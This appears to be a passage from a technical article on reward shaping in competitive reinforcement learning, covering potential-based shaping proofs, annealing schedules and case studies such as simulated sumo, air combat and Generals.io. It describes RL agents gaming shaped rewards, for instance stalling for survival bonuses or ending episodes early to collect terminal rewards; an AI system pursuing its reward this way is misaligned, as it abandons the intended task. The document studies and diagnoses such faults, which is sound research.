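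The attacking agent needed another method in Sumo, because a wrestler that falls loses at once. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the kneeling agent won only 62 and 45 per cent, less than ordinary opponents did. In the original game, the result was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that the fallen wrestler lost. Under the original rule, toppling a victim without contact would have counted as a failure for the attacker, so the tactic's success depended on the game's rules, not on a shaping reward.

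The victims had received shaping rewards early in their own training. These may have contributed to their weaknesses, but the study did not test this. The attackers, however, received only the outcome reward. A standing bonus would probably have discouraged their most successful tactic, in which the blocker lay down instead of standing. With the humanoid bonus used by Bansal and colleagues, this would have reduced the blocker's reward by 10 per step.

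After the runner trained further against the contorted blocker, the blocker's success rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the improved runner, and these won at least as often as the first had. They also lay on the ground, but now they won by tripping the runner.

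## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it does not

A standing bonus changes the best way to play because its total depends on how long the game lasts. Ng and colleagues identified a form of shaping whose total is the same however the agent plays. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives

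F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward by reaching a promising state and gives it back by leaving.

### Why a loop earns nothing

Suppose that, without discounting, an agent moves from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, then to one with potential 3, and back to where it started. It receives shaping rewards of 3, −2 and −1, which add up to 0. The same is true of any loop, because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) reports that early shaping schemes often went wrong because agents could repeatedly collect a reward in one area without being penalized for leaving it.

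With discounting, the shaping rewards over a game of N steps add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. Reaching s₁, for example, adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. Shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount, whoever the opponent is, so a better policy stays better by the same margin.

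The γ in the formula is easy to forget, and without it the agent receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step. With γ = 0.995 and a potential of 1000 in every non-terminal state, this extra reward would be 5 per step, as large as the humanoid's standing bonus in sumo.

### From one agent to two

For a single agent in a Markov decision process, Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other added reward may change it, and that a designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the process.

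*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended both results to Markov games, including games that are not zero-sum. Each agent can have its own potential, as long as it is zero in terminal states. The shaped game then has the same Nash equilibria as the original. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) independently showed that the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive shaping, so a designer can shape just the slower learner without changing them.

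The proof by Lu and colleagues starts from the definition of an equilibrium. Let Qᵢ be the return that agent i expects when the agents take particular actions in state s and follow their equilibrium policies afterwards. At an equilibrium, agent i cannot raise its average Qᵢ by choosing its action differently. This inequality still holds after subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides, because Φᵢ(s) is the same for every action.

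It remains to show that Qᵢ − Φᵢ(s) is the expected return in the shaped game. If rᵢ is the original reward, Vᵢ(s′) is the return expected from the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, then

Qᵢ − Φᵢ(s) = E[rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)] − Φᵢ(s)
= E[rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))].

The second line adds and subtracts γΦᵢ(s′). Its first three terms are the shaped reward, and the last is the return from the next state minus that state's potential, discounted by γ. Expected returns in the shaped game obey this equation, so the same policies are in equilibrium there.

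Lu and colleagues construct a three-state game to show that other forms of shaping can change an equilibrium. One agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle state, and the other agents' actions have no effect. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 5 per step, without discounting. The direct route then earns 5 in bonuses and the detour earns 10. The construction sets the original reward for the direct route to half the difference, 2.5, and gives the detour nothing. The agent should go directly under the original rewards, but the bonus makes the detour better, with a total return of 10 compared with 7.5.

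The result means that no other form is safe in every game, though other bonuses can be harmless in some games. Grześ points out that a shaping reward with the same expected value after every action in every state would also leave the best policy unchanged. One example is a constant bonus in a game that never ends.

Potential-based shaping also ensures that one agent's gain in a zero-sum contest is still the other's loss. The two agents' shaping rewards need not cancel at each step, but over a whole game they add up to −Φ₁(s₀) − Φ₂(s₀), which neither agent can change.

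### Converting a charge for distance

The sumo reward of Bansal and colleagues subtracts a wrestler's distance from the centre at every step. A designer can use the same quantity as a potential by setting Φ to minus the distance.

The table compares the two methods in two short games without discounting. In both, the wrestler starts 2 units from the centre and the game ends on the fourth step. The wrestler walks to the centre and stands there in the first game, and drives its opponent towards the edge in the second. The penalty for each step depends on the wrestler's distance from the centre at the start of that step.

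| Step | Walking in: distance | Per-step charge | Potential-based reward | Pushing out: distance | Per-step charge | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 1 | −2 | +1 | 2 → 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | −1 | +1 | 2 → 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 → 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 → end | 0 | 0 | 3 → end | −3 | +3 |
| Total | | −3 | +2 | | −10 | +2 |

With the per-step charge, the wrestler that pushes its opponent ends up 7 points worse off, and the gap would grow with every further step near the edge. With the potential, both wrestlers receive 2 points, equal to their starting distance from the centre. A beginner still gets an immediate reward for walking to the centre, but a wrestler that stays near the edge to finish the match loses nothing overall.

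At γ = 0.995, the discounted totals are again exactly 2, but some steps give the wrong signal. A wrestler standing still 3 units from the centre receives 3 − 0.995 × 3 = 0.015 per step. The reward stays positive even if the wrestler moves outwards, as long as each step is less than about 0.015 units. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that every continuous potential has some fault of this kind. Negative potentials can reward small steps away from the goal, and positive ones can penalise small steps towards it.

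These errors cancel by the end of the game, but an agent that has just started learning relies heavily on the rewards for individual steps. The errors may be common in simulated wrestling, where a body moves only slightly in each step. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially towards the goal. If the designer also corrects for the ordinary step reward and the agent's starting estimates, every change above a fixed minimum size gets the right sign.

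A reward for approaching the opponent can be converted in the same way, by setting Φ to minus the distance between the wrestlers. The theorem still applies because both positions are part of the state. In RoboSumo, a wrestler could collect the reward for speed towards its opponent throughout an endless chase, but with the potential, the chase adds nothing to its total.

### The survival bonus as an incomplete potential

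A constant reward of c per step is equivalent to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), as Müller and Kudenko note, except on the step that ends the game, because the potential has to be zero there. For the humanoid's bonus of 5 and γ = 0.995, this gives 5/(−0.005) = −1000. While the game continues, each step pays

0.995 × (−1000) − (−1000) = 5.

On the last step the potential rises to 0, and the agent receives 0 − (−1000) = 1000, whether it wins, loses or draws. Over a game of N steps, the shaping rewards are worth

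1000(1 − γᴺ⁻¹) + 1000γᴺ⁻¹ = 1000,

whatever the value of N.

An ordinary survival bonus gives a reward of 5 on the last step instead of 1000, so it rewards long games. The next table adds the missing reward to the earlier sumo calculation, with rewards of 1000 for a win and −1000 for a loss or a draw.

| | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Complete potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at step 50 | 778 | 1000 | 1778 |
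| Loss at step 50 | −778 | −557 | 222 |
| Time-out at step 500 | −82 | 837 | 918 |
| Break-even probability | 45% | 90% | 45% |

The complete potential adds 1000 to every result and restores the break-even probability to its original value. But it also removes the incentive the bonus was meant to create, because a wrestler that falls after 10 steps now gets as much from the shaping as one that stands for 500. To teach balance, a potential has to differ between states, for example by rising with the height of the torso. The agent then loses reward as soon as it begins to sink and regains it by straightening up.

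The large final reward can also lead an agent to learn a poor policy. Müller and Kudenko tested constant shifts of the potential in Cart Pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives 1 for each step, up to 500 steps. At the task's discount factor of 0.99, a shift that adds 1 to the reward for each step before the pole falls adds 100 on the step when it falls. Balancing the pole was still the best policy, yet with every positive shift they tried, test episodes ended almost immediately.

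The agents had probably learned to collect the final reward by dropping the pole. Müller and Kudenko warn that large positive rewards at the end can make an agent focus on ending the episode anywhere. In sumo, the complete potential would likewise give a wrestler a reward of 1000 for stepping out of the ring, exactly offsetting the penalty for losing on that step. To stop a survival bonus from rewarding long games, a designer will usually do better to remove the bonus than to complete it.

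### Potentials at the end of a game

Grześ shows that an agent can prefer the worse of two final states if their potentials are not zero. In the example, the two states give rewards of 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1000 and 10. The reward plus the discounted potential is then 1000γ for the first state and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

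The potential therefore has to be zero wherever a game stops, and Grześ applies this to games that stop at a step limit too. A state where one game stops can keep its usual potential in games that continue past it. Garrido-Merchán argues in a worked example that shaping preserves the ranking of policies because the total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states. That argument also requires the last state's potential to be zero, because an agent's actions determine which state comes last.

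In sumo, suppose the designer assigns a potential of 500 to states where the opponent is close to the edge, and sets the potential to zero after a win or a loss but not after a time-out. A wrestler that has its opponent at the edge when time runs out then receives −1000 + 500 = −500 for the draw. A last-moment attack is worthwhile only if its success rate is at least 25 per cent, whereas any chance of success was enough under the original rules.

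An uncancelled potential can also create a new equilibrium. Grześ uses a two-step game in which two agents receive the same reward. The first agent can choose a branch that always pays 9, or one that pays 10 if both agents choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Choosing different actions is never an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by taking the 9. But if the designer leaves a potential of 30 in the state that follows a mismatch, the payoff for a mismatch rises from −10 to 20 without discounting, and neither agent wants to change its action.

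A leftover potential can do the same in a contest. If both wrestlers in the earlier ring game kept a potential of 5 at a time-out, each would receive 5 if both waited, and mutual waiting would become an equilibrium, as it did with the standing bonus.

The health reward that Oh and colleagues gave their fighting-game agents nearly had the potential-based form. Without discounting, it adds up to the change in the two fighters' health difference over the duel. The agents kept this total at the end, so it worked as an additional outcome reward for winning by a large margin, which changes the game, though a designer may want that.

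If the learning algorithm instead treats a stop as an interruption and adds the critic's estimate of later rewards, the final state must keep its potential. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates the original return minus Φ, and the potential cancels that subtraction. Setting it to zero would reintroduce the bias that the rule is meant to prevent.

Even when the potential is correctly set to zero at the end of an episode, the final shaping reward can mislead an agent that cannot observe the clock, because the agent associates the reward with wherever it happened to be. Müller and Kudenko saw this in a grid world where an agent lost 1 point per step until it reached a goal, and episodes stopped after at most 250 steps. They shifted the potential to cancel the step penalty, which also created a large positive reward at the end. In some training runs, the agent got stuck returning to squares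 where earlier episodes had stopped. With the best shifts, the agent in each run either learned very quickly or did not learn at all within the training budget.

### Preserved equilibria and different play

A game can have several equilibria, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. The reason is clearest in Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between entries for the same state.

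Devlin and Kudenko extended this proof to several agents learning at once. Shaping one agent therefore has the same effect on its opponent as giving that agent different starting estimates. The shaped agent tries different actions early on, which changes both agents' experience and possibly the equilibrium they reach. Devlin and Kudenko confirmed experimentally that the final pair of policies can differ.

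In the ring game with an ordinary standing bonus, both mutual attack and mutual waiting are equilibria. A potential that rises as the wrestlers approach each other might lead them to practise fighting early and settle into mutual attack, while one that rises with distance might lead them to wait. Both equilibria would remain under either potential, so neither would correct the fault in the standing bonus.

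Lu and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum game, each agent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Agents can still play differently in different equilibria. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and any attack is equally likely to win or lose the match. Attacking and waiting for a draw both return 0 on average, so wrestlers that always fight and wrestlers that always time out can both be in equilibrium. Two training runs with different potentials could therefore produce very different time-out rates even though the shaping is correct in both.

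Designers can use this effect deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three shaping schemes in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. The schemes encouraged players to stay a minimum distance from teammates or take on specific roles.

The theorem does not guarantee that agents reach any equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko assume that agents learning separately will eventually reach one, although not necessarily the best. Garrido-Merchán discusses results showing that no general guarantee of this is possible for agents that adjust their play without using each other's rewards. If two wrestlers keep cycling between strategies, each beating the opponent's previous one, we can predict little about how they will play when training stops from the equilibria that shaping preserves.

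### Training that stops early

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, distinguish between leaving the optimal policy unchanged and making the agent perform at least as well as an unshaped one after some finite amount of training. Potential-based shaping guarantees only the first, and a badly chosen potential can make learning worse.

Even with an ideal potential, learning can be slow if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using as the potential the return that the best policy would earn from each square. This gives the best action in every state a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action a negative one. The learner made fast progress when its Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

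If the agent's initial value estimates are too high, it has to try every action, perhaps many times, before it can identify the best one. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, and it may keep repeating a poor choice. The completed survival bonus is an extreme case of the second problem, because it is equivalent to lowering every initial estimate by 1000.

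A designer of a two-agent game cannot expect to find a perfect potential. Lu and colleagues recommend using an approximation of the return an agent would earn at equilibrium. Calculating that return exactly requires a full model of the game. During self-play, the return an agent can expect from a state also changes as its opponent improves.

Potential-based shaping may help less in methods with a critic, such as the one Bansal and colleagues used. A fully accurate critic would learn the original expected return minus Φ, so the shaping would cancel when the algorithm compares actions. Any benefit would have to come while the critic is still inaccurate, which is when an untrained humanoid most needs help. How much the shaping helps at that stage has to be tested.

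A designer can also change the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential. When the potential changes, the shaping rewards cancel only if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arrival. If it received 10 and the designer has since lowered that state's potential to 4, it must still lose 10.

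Under that condition, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers can revise potentials using the agent's own estimates, human feedback or another optimisation process. This can help or hinder learning within a limited time. For algorithms that learn repeatedly from stored experience, the paper describes a consistent alternative, which is to recompute both terms of each stored reward with the current potential.

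### Rewards that a potential cannot repair

Potential-based shaping preserves both good play and the faults in the original reward. If mutual stalling is an equilibrium under the rules alone, it remains one after shaping. Müller and Kudenko make a similar point about single-agent tasks, where the incentive to finish in the goal has to come from the original reward.

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) use potential-based shaping to encourage simulated football teams to play in line with human common sense. Their potential uses a model trained to match images with text to measure how closely an image of the pitch fits an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". They set the potential to zero at the last step. They report more wins and more human-like play, and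 prove that the shaping does not change the equilibria.

Both claims can be true if the shaping led the teams to a different equilibrium or improved their learning, which was still incomplete. But the potential cannot make a human-like style more rewarding in the long run if the game rewards a different style. A lasting preference for the human-like style would require a reward that changes the game.

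A reward for the other agent's success usually changes the set of equilibria. Garrido-Merchán uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium.

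The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector received 7, the sum after a single defection would also be 7, and the equilibria would be the two outcomes in which exactly one player defects. The added reward creates a different game in both versions. Garrido-Merchán argues that designers should report such a change as a new problem, not as a faster way of solving the old one.

In a contest, a potential can depend on the opponent's position or remaining health, which are part of the state, but not on the opponent's current action or reward. A wrestler can therefore earn a potential-based reward for driving its opponent towards the edge, but it loses that reward if the opponent recovers. In RoboSumo, the agent keeps its reward for a hard shove even if the opponent recovers.

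## Phasing shaping out, or doing without it

A designer who cannot find a good potential can use an ordinary shaping reward until the agents have learned the basics, then withdraw it and train them on the outcome reward alone. Some recent systems use no shaping and make the early games easier instead.

### A bonus that fades on a schedule

Bansal and colleagues combine the two rewards with a weight α:

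rₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·Zₜ.

Here sₜ is the shaping reward at step t, and Zₜ is the outcome reward on the last step of the game and 0 on all others. The weight α falls linearly to 0 over 500 iterations of training, or 1000 in the penalty shoot-out. The paper puts this at about 10 to 15 per cent of a typical run. Each iteration uses 409,600 steps of play, so the sumo agents receive some shaping for about 205 million steps.

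The formula also reduces the outcome reward early in training. If α starts at 1, a humanoid wrestler at first receives 5 per step for standing and nothing for winning. Halfway through the schedule, the two rewards have equal weight, as they did throughout training for the agents that kept their shaping and learned only to stand in the middle of the ring. Until then, the annealed wrestlers therefore have even less reason to attack than those agents did.

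The next table uses the earlier example, in which an attack ends the match at step 50 and a stalling wrestler survives until step 500. With the humanoid's bonus, the break-even probability is about 0.45/(1 − α).

| Iteration | α | Bonus per step | Reward for a win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Stalling beats a certain win |
| 125 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 250 | Stalling beats a certain win |
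| 250 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 500 | 90% |
| 375 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 750 | 60% |
| 450 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 900 | 50% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 45% |

Under these assumptions, stalling earns more reward than even a certain win for about the first 224 iterations. This probably does little harm, because a humanoid that is still learning to stand has no good attack to give up. It then has roughly 3000 to 4500 further iterations in which only the outcome counts.

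### Fading too early or too late

If α falls too early, the agents face the problem that shaping was supposed to solve. Two humanoids that cannot stand draw almost every match, so the algorithm can learn almost nothing from the outcome reward.

The shoot-out's schedule may be twice as long because agents need more skills before they can score. Bansal and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they report that the kicker failed to learn when the ball and both agents started in widely varying positions. With fixed positions, it learned to kick, but only from those positions. They solved this by starting with little variation and increasing it during training.

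If α falls too late, the agents practise the wrong behaviour for longer, and it may become hard to change. A policy explores by varying its actions at random, and this variation can shrink during training. Many designers add an entropy bonus, a small reward for varied actions, but Bansal and colleagues did not. If a wrestler has almost stopped pushing by the time winning begins to count, the algorithm has few attacks to learn from.

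Stopping the schedule just short of zero can also leave the fault in place. Mutual waiting was an equilibrium in the ring game with a standing bonus of 0.01 per step. With this annealing formula, it remains an equilibrium until α drops below about 0.05, which is only in the last 24 of 500 iterations. Keeping a tenth of the shaping as a precaution would therefore still reward both wrestlers for waiting.

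Fading the bonus out gradually has an advantage over removing it suddenly, because the critic can adjust along the way. In a 500-step match, a critic trained with the full humanoid bonus would estimate the value of standing at up to 918. If the bonus were removed all at once, the critic would greatly overestimate returns until it adjusted. A fade over 500 iterations changes α by only 0.2 percentage points per iteration.

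Bansal and colleagues compared annealing the shaping reward with keeping it permanently. They did not compare schedules of different lengths, so their experiment supports fading the reward out but not the choice of 500 iterations. They used 500 iterations for both the ant and the humanoid, although the ant needs much less help to stay on its feet.

### Practice before the contest

Training can also be divided into separate tasks, so that no shaping reward is left when the agents first meet. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *HARL-A*, use three stages for their robot sumo:

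1. The four-legged Anymal learns to walk. It receives rewards for a good gait, for being close to a target point and for reaching it.
2. Each robot learns to push a block out of the ring on its own.
3. The block disappears, and the teams compete for the outcome reward alone.

The robots keep the same policy network in every stage, so the number of inputs can't change. Inputs used only in later stages, such as those describing an opponent, are set to zero until then.

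The first two stages have no opponent, so while a robot is learning to walk or push, their rewards cannot make it stall in a contest or settle into collecting a bonus alongside another robot. In the second stage, the robot gains a fixed amount when the block leaves the ring and loses the same amount when the robot itself leaves, so following the block out cancels the gain. This usefully resembles the contest, where both teams receive 0 if they go out together.

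The drawback is that a block does not dodge or push back, so a robot may enter the contest with a habit of charging straight ahead. The change of reward is also sudden, so the critic has to learn the value of each position again. Peterson and colleagues do not compare their robots with others that skipped the practice stages, so it is unclear how much the stages helped.

### Fading at the learner's pace

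A fixed schedule takes no account of how well the agent is doing. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, reduce the shaping only when the policy appears to have settled. A homotopy is a continuous change from one problem into another, here from a shaped reward to the original one. The reward at each step is

R + q·R_extra,

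where R is the original reward, R_extra is the shaping reward, and q falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps. Unlike the formula for sumo, this keeps the original reward at full strength from the beginning.

To decide when to lower q, the algorithm records how much each recent update changed the policy and fits a straight line to these values. If the line is almost flat, the algorithm lowers q by one step and continues training from the current policy. The test is imperfect because the line is also flat when the policy is still changing at a steady rate.

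Zhu and colleagues prove that a path exists from the solution of the shaped problem to that of the original, but a learning agent may not follow it. In the ring game, for example, the best policy switches from stalling to attacking once the bonus is small enough, but an agent that has never practised attacking may go on stalling.

The task is a duel between two aircraft, each trying to reach a firing position behind the other. The original reward depends on whether the aircraft wins or loses, and includes a penalty for every step of the game. The shaping reward adds a penalty that grows as the aircraft points further away from a good firing position. Within firing range, it also subtracts an amount that depends on the distance to the opponent.

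As printed, this shaping reward has two faults. First, its distance penalty applies only inside firing range, where it is never less than a fixed amount per step, so an aircraft can avoid it by staying out of range. Second, all its terms are penalties, so an aircraft that cannot win quickly has a reason to end the game by losing.

The researchers first tested each agent against an aircraft that only flew level. The table gives the share of 10,000 games that each agent won from four starting situations.

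| Starting situation | Original reward only | Shaping kept | Shaping faded out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Head-on | 73.3% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Disadvantage | 6.6% | 0% | 98.4% |

The agent that kept its shaping did worst from every start except the easiest. From a neutral start, it lost or failed in almost every game, and its games lasted 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 33.2 for the agent whose shaping faded out. This is consistent with losing early to escape the penalties, though the agent could also have flown badly for other reasons. The same shaping helped when it was temporary, since the agent that had it only at first also beat the one that never had it.

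The results are less clear when the trained agents fight each other. Zhu and colleagues report that the agent with fading shaping won 67.4 per cent of its duels with the other two, excluding draws. Between a third and a half of its games against the agent trained on the original reward were draws. With draws included, it won about 51 per cent of its games overall, though it still won more often than it lost in every pairing.

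Against a copy of itself, it drew 75,228 of 100,000 duels, while the agent that kept its shaping drew only one. Zhu and colleagues interpret the draws as a sign of balanced play, and two aircraft that can each deny the other a firing position would draw often. The tables cover one agent per method, so chance in training may explain some of the differences.

### Paying for gates instead of progress

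*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) tests whether competition can replace dense shaping from the start. It trains two small quadcopters to race each other on courses marked by gates. Earlier systems usually rewarded a drone at every step for getting closer to the next gate. Here, a drone instead receives 10 for passing a gate ahead of its opponent, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for rapid turns.

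This reward still contains shaping, although the researchers call it a sparse reward for winning. On a course with six gates, a drone that leads all the way receives 110 per lap, including 60 from the gates, while a drone that trails all the way receives 30. The gate rewards help a drone that has never finished a lap, and they are harder to exploit than a standing bonus because the drone has to fly the course to collect them.

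Without discounting, the progress reward between two gates works like a potential, so a detour does not reduce the total. But the first part of a detour loses reward immediately, and a drone that has not yet learned what lies beyond the detour may never try it. Pasumarti and colleagues placed obstacles so that drones had to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it.

In simulation and in real flights, drones trained with the event-based reward did better than drones trained alone with a progress reward, especially on courses with obstacles. They also transferred better from simulation to real hardware. They outperformed drones trained in pairs with a progress reward and a bonus for overtaking. They learned to block and overtake although their reward had no term for either.

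### Faster learning at a price

*Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) shows what a designer can gain and lose by keeping the shaping throughout training. In its simulated game of capture-the-flag between two marine robots, an attacker tries to take a flag and bring it home, and a defender tries to tag the attacker first. Only the defender learned, against either an easy attacker that followed a fixed path or a hard one that dodged.

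The defender scored points for tags and lost points when the attacker took the flag or when the defender left the field. Kliem and Dasgupta added three kinds of shaping: a penalty near the boundary, a reward for being near the attacker, and a reward for saving energy by stopping or holding a steady course. They cite potential-based shaping, but their printed formulas reward the current distance or action at each step, so the shaping can change the best policy.

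Shaping made the defender learn faster against both attackers. Its final score stayed about the same against the easy attacker but fell by about 20 per cent against the hard one. Each term also changed how it played:

- The boundary penalty kept the defender in a smaller area. This worked against the easy attacker, which came through the middle, but left gaps for the hard one.
- The reward for approaching the attacker, combined with the boundary penalty, often drew the defender out of bounds. Making the boundary penalty about twice as strong as the approach reward corrected this.
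- The energy reward taught the defender to wait almost motionless beside its flag and tag the attacker on its way out. Its score against the hard attacker fell by 50 to 60 per cent.

Kliem and Dasgupta count the last result as a success because the defender saved energy and could still make tags. The loss of points may be acceptable if saving energy matters in the real task. But if rewarding it was only meant to help training, the defender has learned to stand still for the same reason as the sumo wrestlers.

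Doubling the slope of the boundary and approach rewards removed the loss of score against the hard attacker but worsened results against the easy one, so the right strength depended on the opponent. Because the opponent changes throughout training in self-play, a weight that works early may be wrong later.

Shaping did help the defender to handle both opponents. When the attacker's type varied at random between training games, the defender without shaping had not settled on a policy after 800,000 steps, while one with the doubled rewards learned to play both. Shaping also prevented a defender that met the attackers one after the other from losing skill against the first while learning to face the second. The runs were short, with less than half a per cent of the play that Bansal and colleagues used for the shaped phase of sumo alone. Nobody tested whether fading the rewards out would have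 kept the benefits without the lower score.

### How much computing power replaces shaping

The strategy game Generals.io provides the most direct evidence on when shaping stops being necessary. Two players expand across a grid, gather armies and try to capture each other's base, mostly out of each other's sight. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then improved it by self-play. They added potential-based shaping, in which the potential rose with the agent's share of land, armies and castles (cells that produce more troops).

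Without shaping, the agent gathered its army and attacked most of the time rather than stalling, and experienced human players could fend it off. The shaped agent built up an advantage before taking risks and won 71.9 per cent of 2000 games against the unshaped one. After 36 hours of training on one GPU, a version that also trained against several earlier agents ranked among the top 25 human players.

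Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a later agent with neither shaping nor human examples. Its only rewards were 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if a game reached 2048 turns. The agent came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training took seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours.

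The agent still needed help at first, because random moves rarely capture a distant base. Straka and colleagues therefore started the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent advanced a stage once it won at least 60 per cent of test games against an opponent that moved at random. Starting with the bases close together makes wins common enough to learn from without rewarding anything else, so there is no bonus to remove later. It can still teach habits that suit short distances, such as rushing straight for the enemy base, but those habits then lead to losses when the bases are farther apart.

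To measure the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents for 48 hours each on one GPU. Four received only the outcome reward, and four also received a potential based on land and armies. All eight used the same sequence of starting distances.

| Training time | Average lead of the shaped agents | Direct games won by the shaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 150 Elo | 75% |
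| 48 hours | About 90 Elo | 65% |

The shaped agents were slightly behind at the very start, then led in all four pairs for a long time. After 48 hours, two pairs were level, and the shaped agent still led in the other two by 152 and 219 Elo. The average lead of about 90 Elo is therefore not typical of any pair, and four pairs are too few to tell whether the remaining gaps would close.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect that they would, since a potential acts like a change in the agent's starting estimates. Knowing in advance that land and armies are valuable helps an agent with little experience. After enough games, the agent can learn their value from wins and losses, so the advance knowledge should matter less. Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the lead would shrink further with more training. They trained their final agent on roughly ten times as many frames as the agents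 in the comparison, but did not train a shaped agent on that scale.

The final agent's success therefore shows that shaping was unnecessary for superhuman play, but not that it would have been useless. Its 22–1 record against the earlier, shaped agent does not show that either, because the two also differ in network, simulator and amount of training. For a researcher with one GPU and two days, the measured results still favour a well-designed potential.

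Training with more computing power can make a shaping potential redundant, but it is more likely to expose the fault in a permanent standing bonus that changes the best policy. With little training, an agent may never discover that standing still earns more reward than winning.

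## Measuring whether shaping has distorted play

Training software usually plots total reward and the win rate against the training partner, and both can look good while agents learn to stall. In the ring game with a standing bonus, for example, each wrestler's average return rises from 1 to 5 if both stop attacking and wait for time to run out. Even without shaping, total reward is a poor measure of progress because it depends on the opponent's skill, as Unity's *ELO Rating System* warns. An agent that improves at the same pace as its opponent earns the same reward as before.

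The win rate is also a poor measure of skill, because two equally matched wrestlers each win about half of their decided matches whether they are both good or both bad. Elo ratings are better at showing whether an agent beats its earlier versions, but Baker and colleagues point out that the ratings do not show whether the improvement comes from new skills or from refining old ones.

### Splitting the reward into its terms

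The easiest check is to log each shaping term and the outcome reward separately. The table lists them separately for the earlier humanoid sumo example, with a standing bonus of 5 and a discount factor of 0.995 (figures rounded).

| | Standing bonus | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack decided at step 50, won half the time | 222 | 0 | 222 |
| Stall until the time-out at step 500 | 918 | −82 | 837 |

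Stalling earns a higher total reward than attacking, but a lower outcome reward. If the logged bonus rises during training while the outcome reward falls, the agent is probably giving up wins for bonuses.

A large reward term has almost no influence on what the agent does if it contributes about the same return after every action. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) train the critic to estimate the future return from each term separately. They measure a term's influence by how much the agent's preferred action would change without that term's estimate. The practical version of this measure covers only one step of policy improvement, so it cannot show what the agent would have learned if the term had never existed.

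### Counting what happens in the games

The next check is to record how often games time out, how long they last, how much contact the agents make and how often they leave the permitted area. Long games with little contact suggest stalling, while long games with constant contact may mean that the agents are evenly matched.

A time-out rate of zero can also be a sign of a fault. In *Hyperparameter Tuning & Zoo Mixing Analysis*, a study of simulated tag, a hider had to survive 200 steps to win, but the training program restarted the game every 32 steps. The hider could therefore never win, and the seeker's win rate was 100 per cent whatever the training settings.

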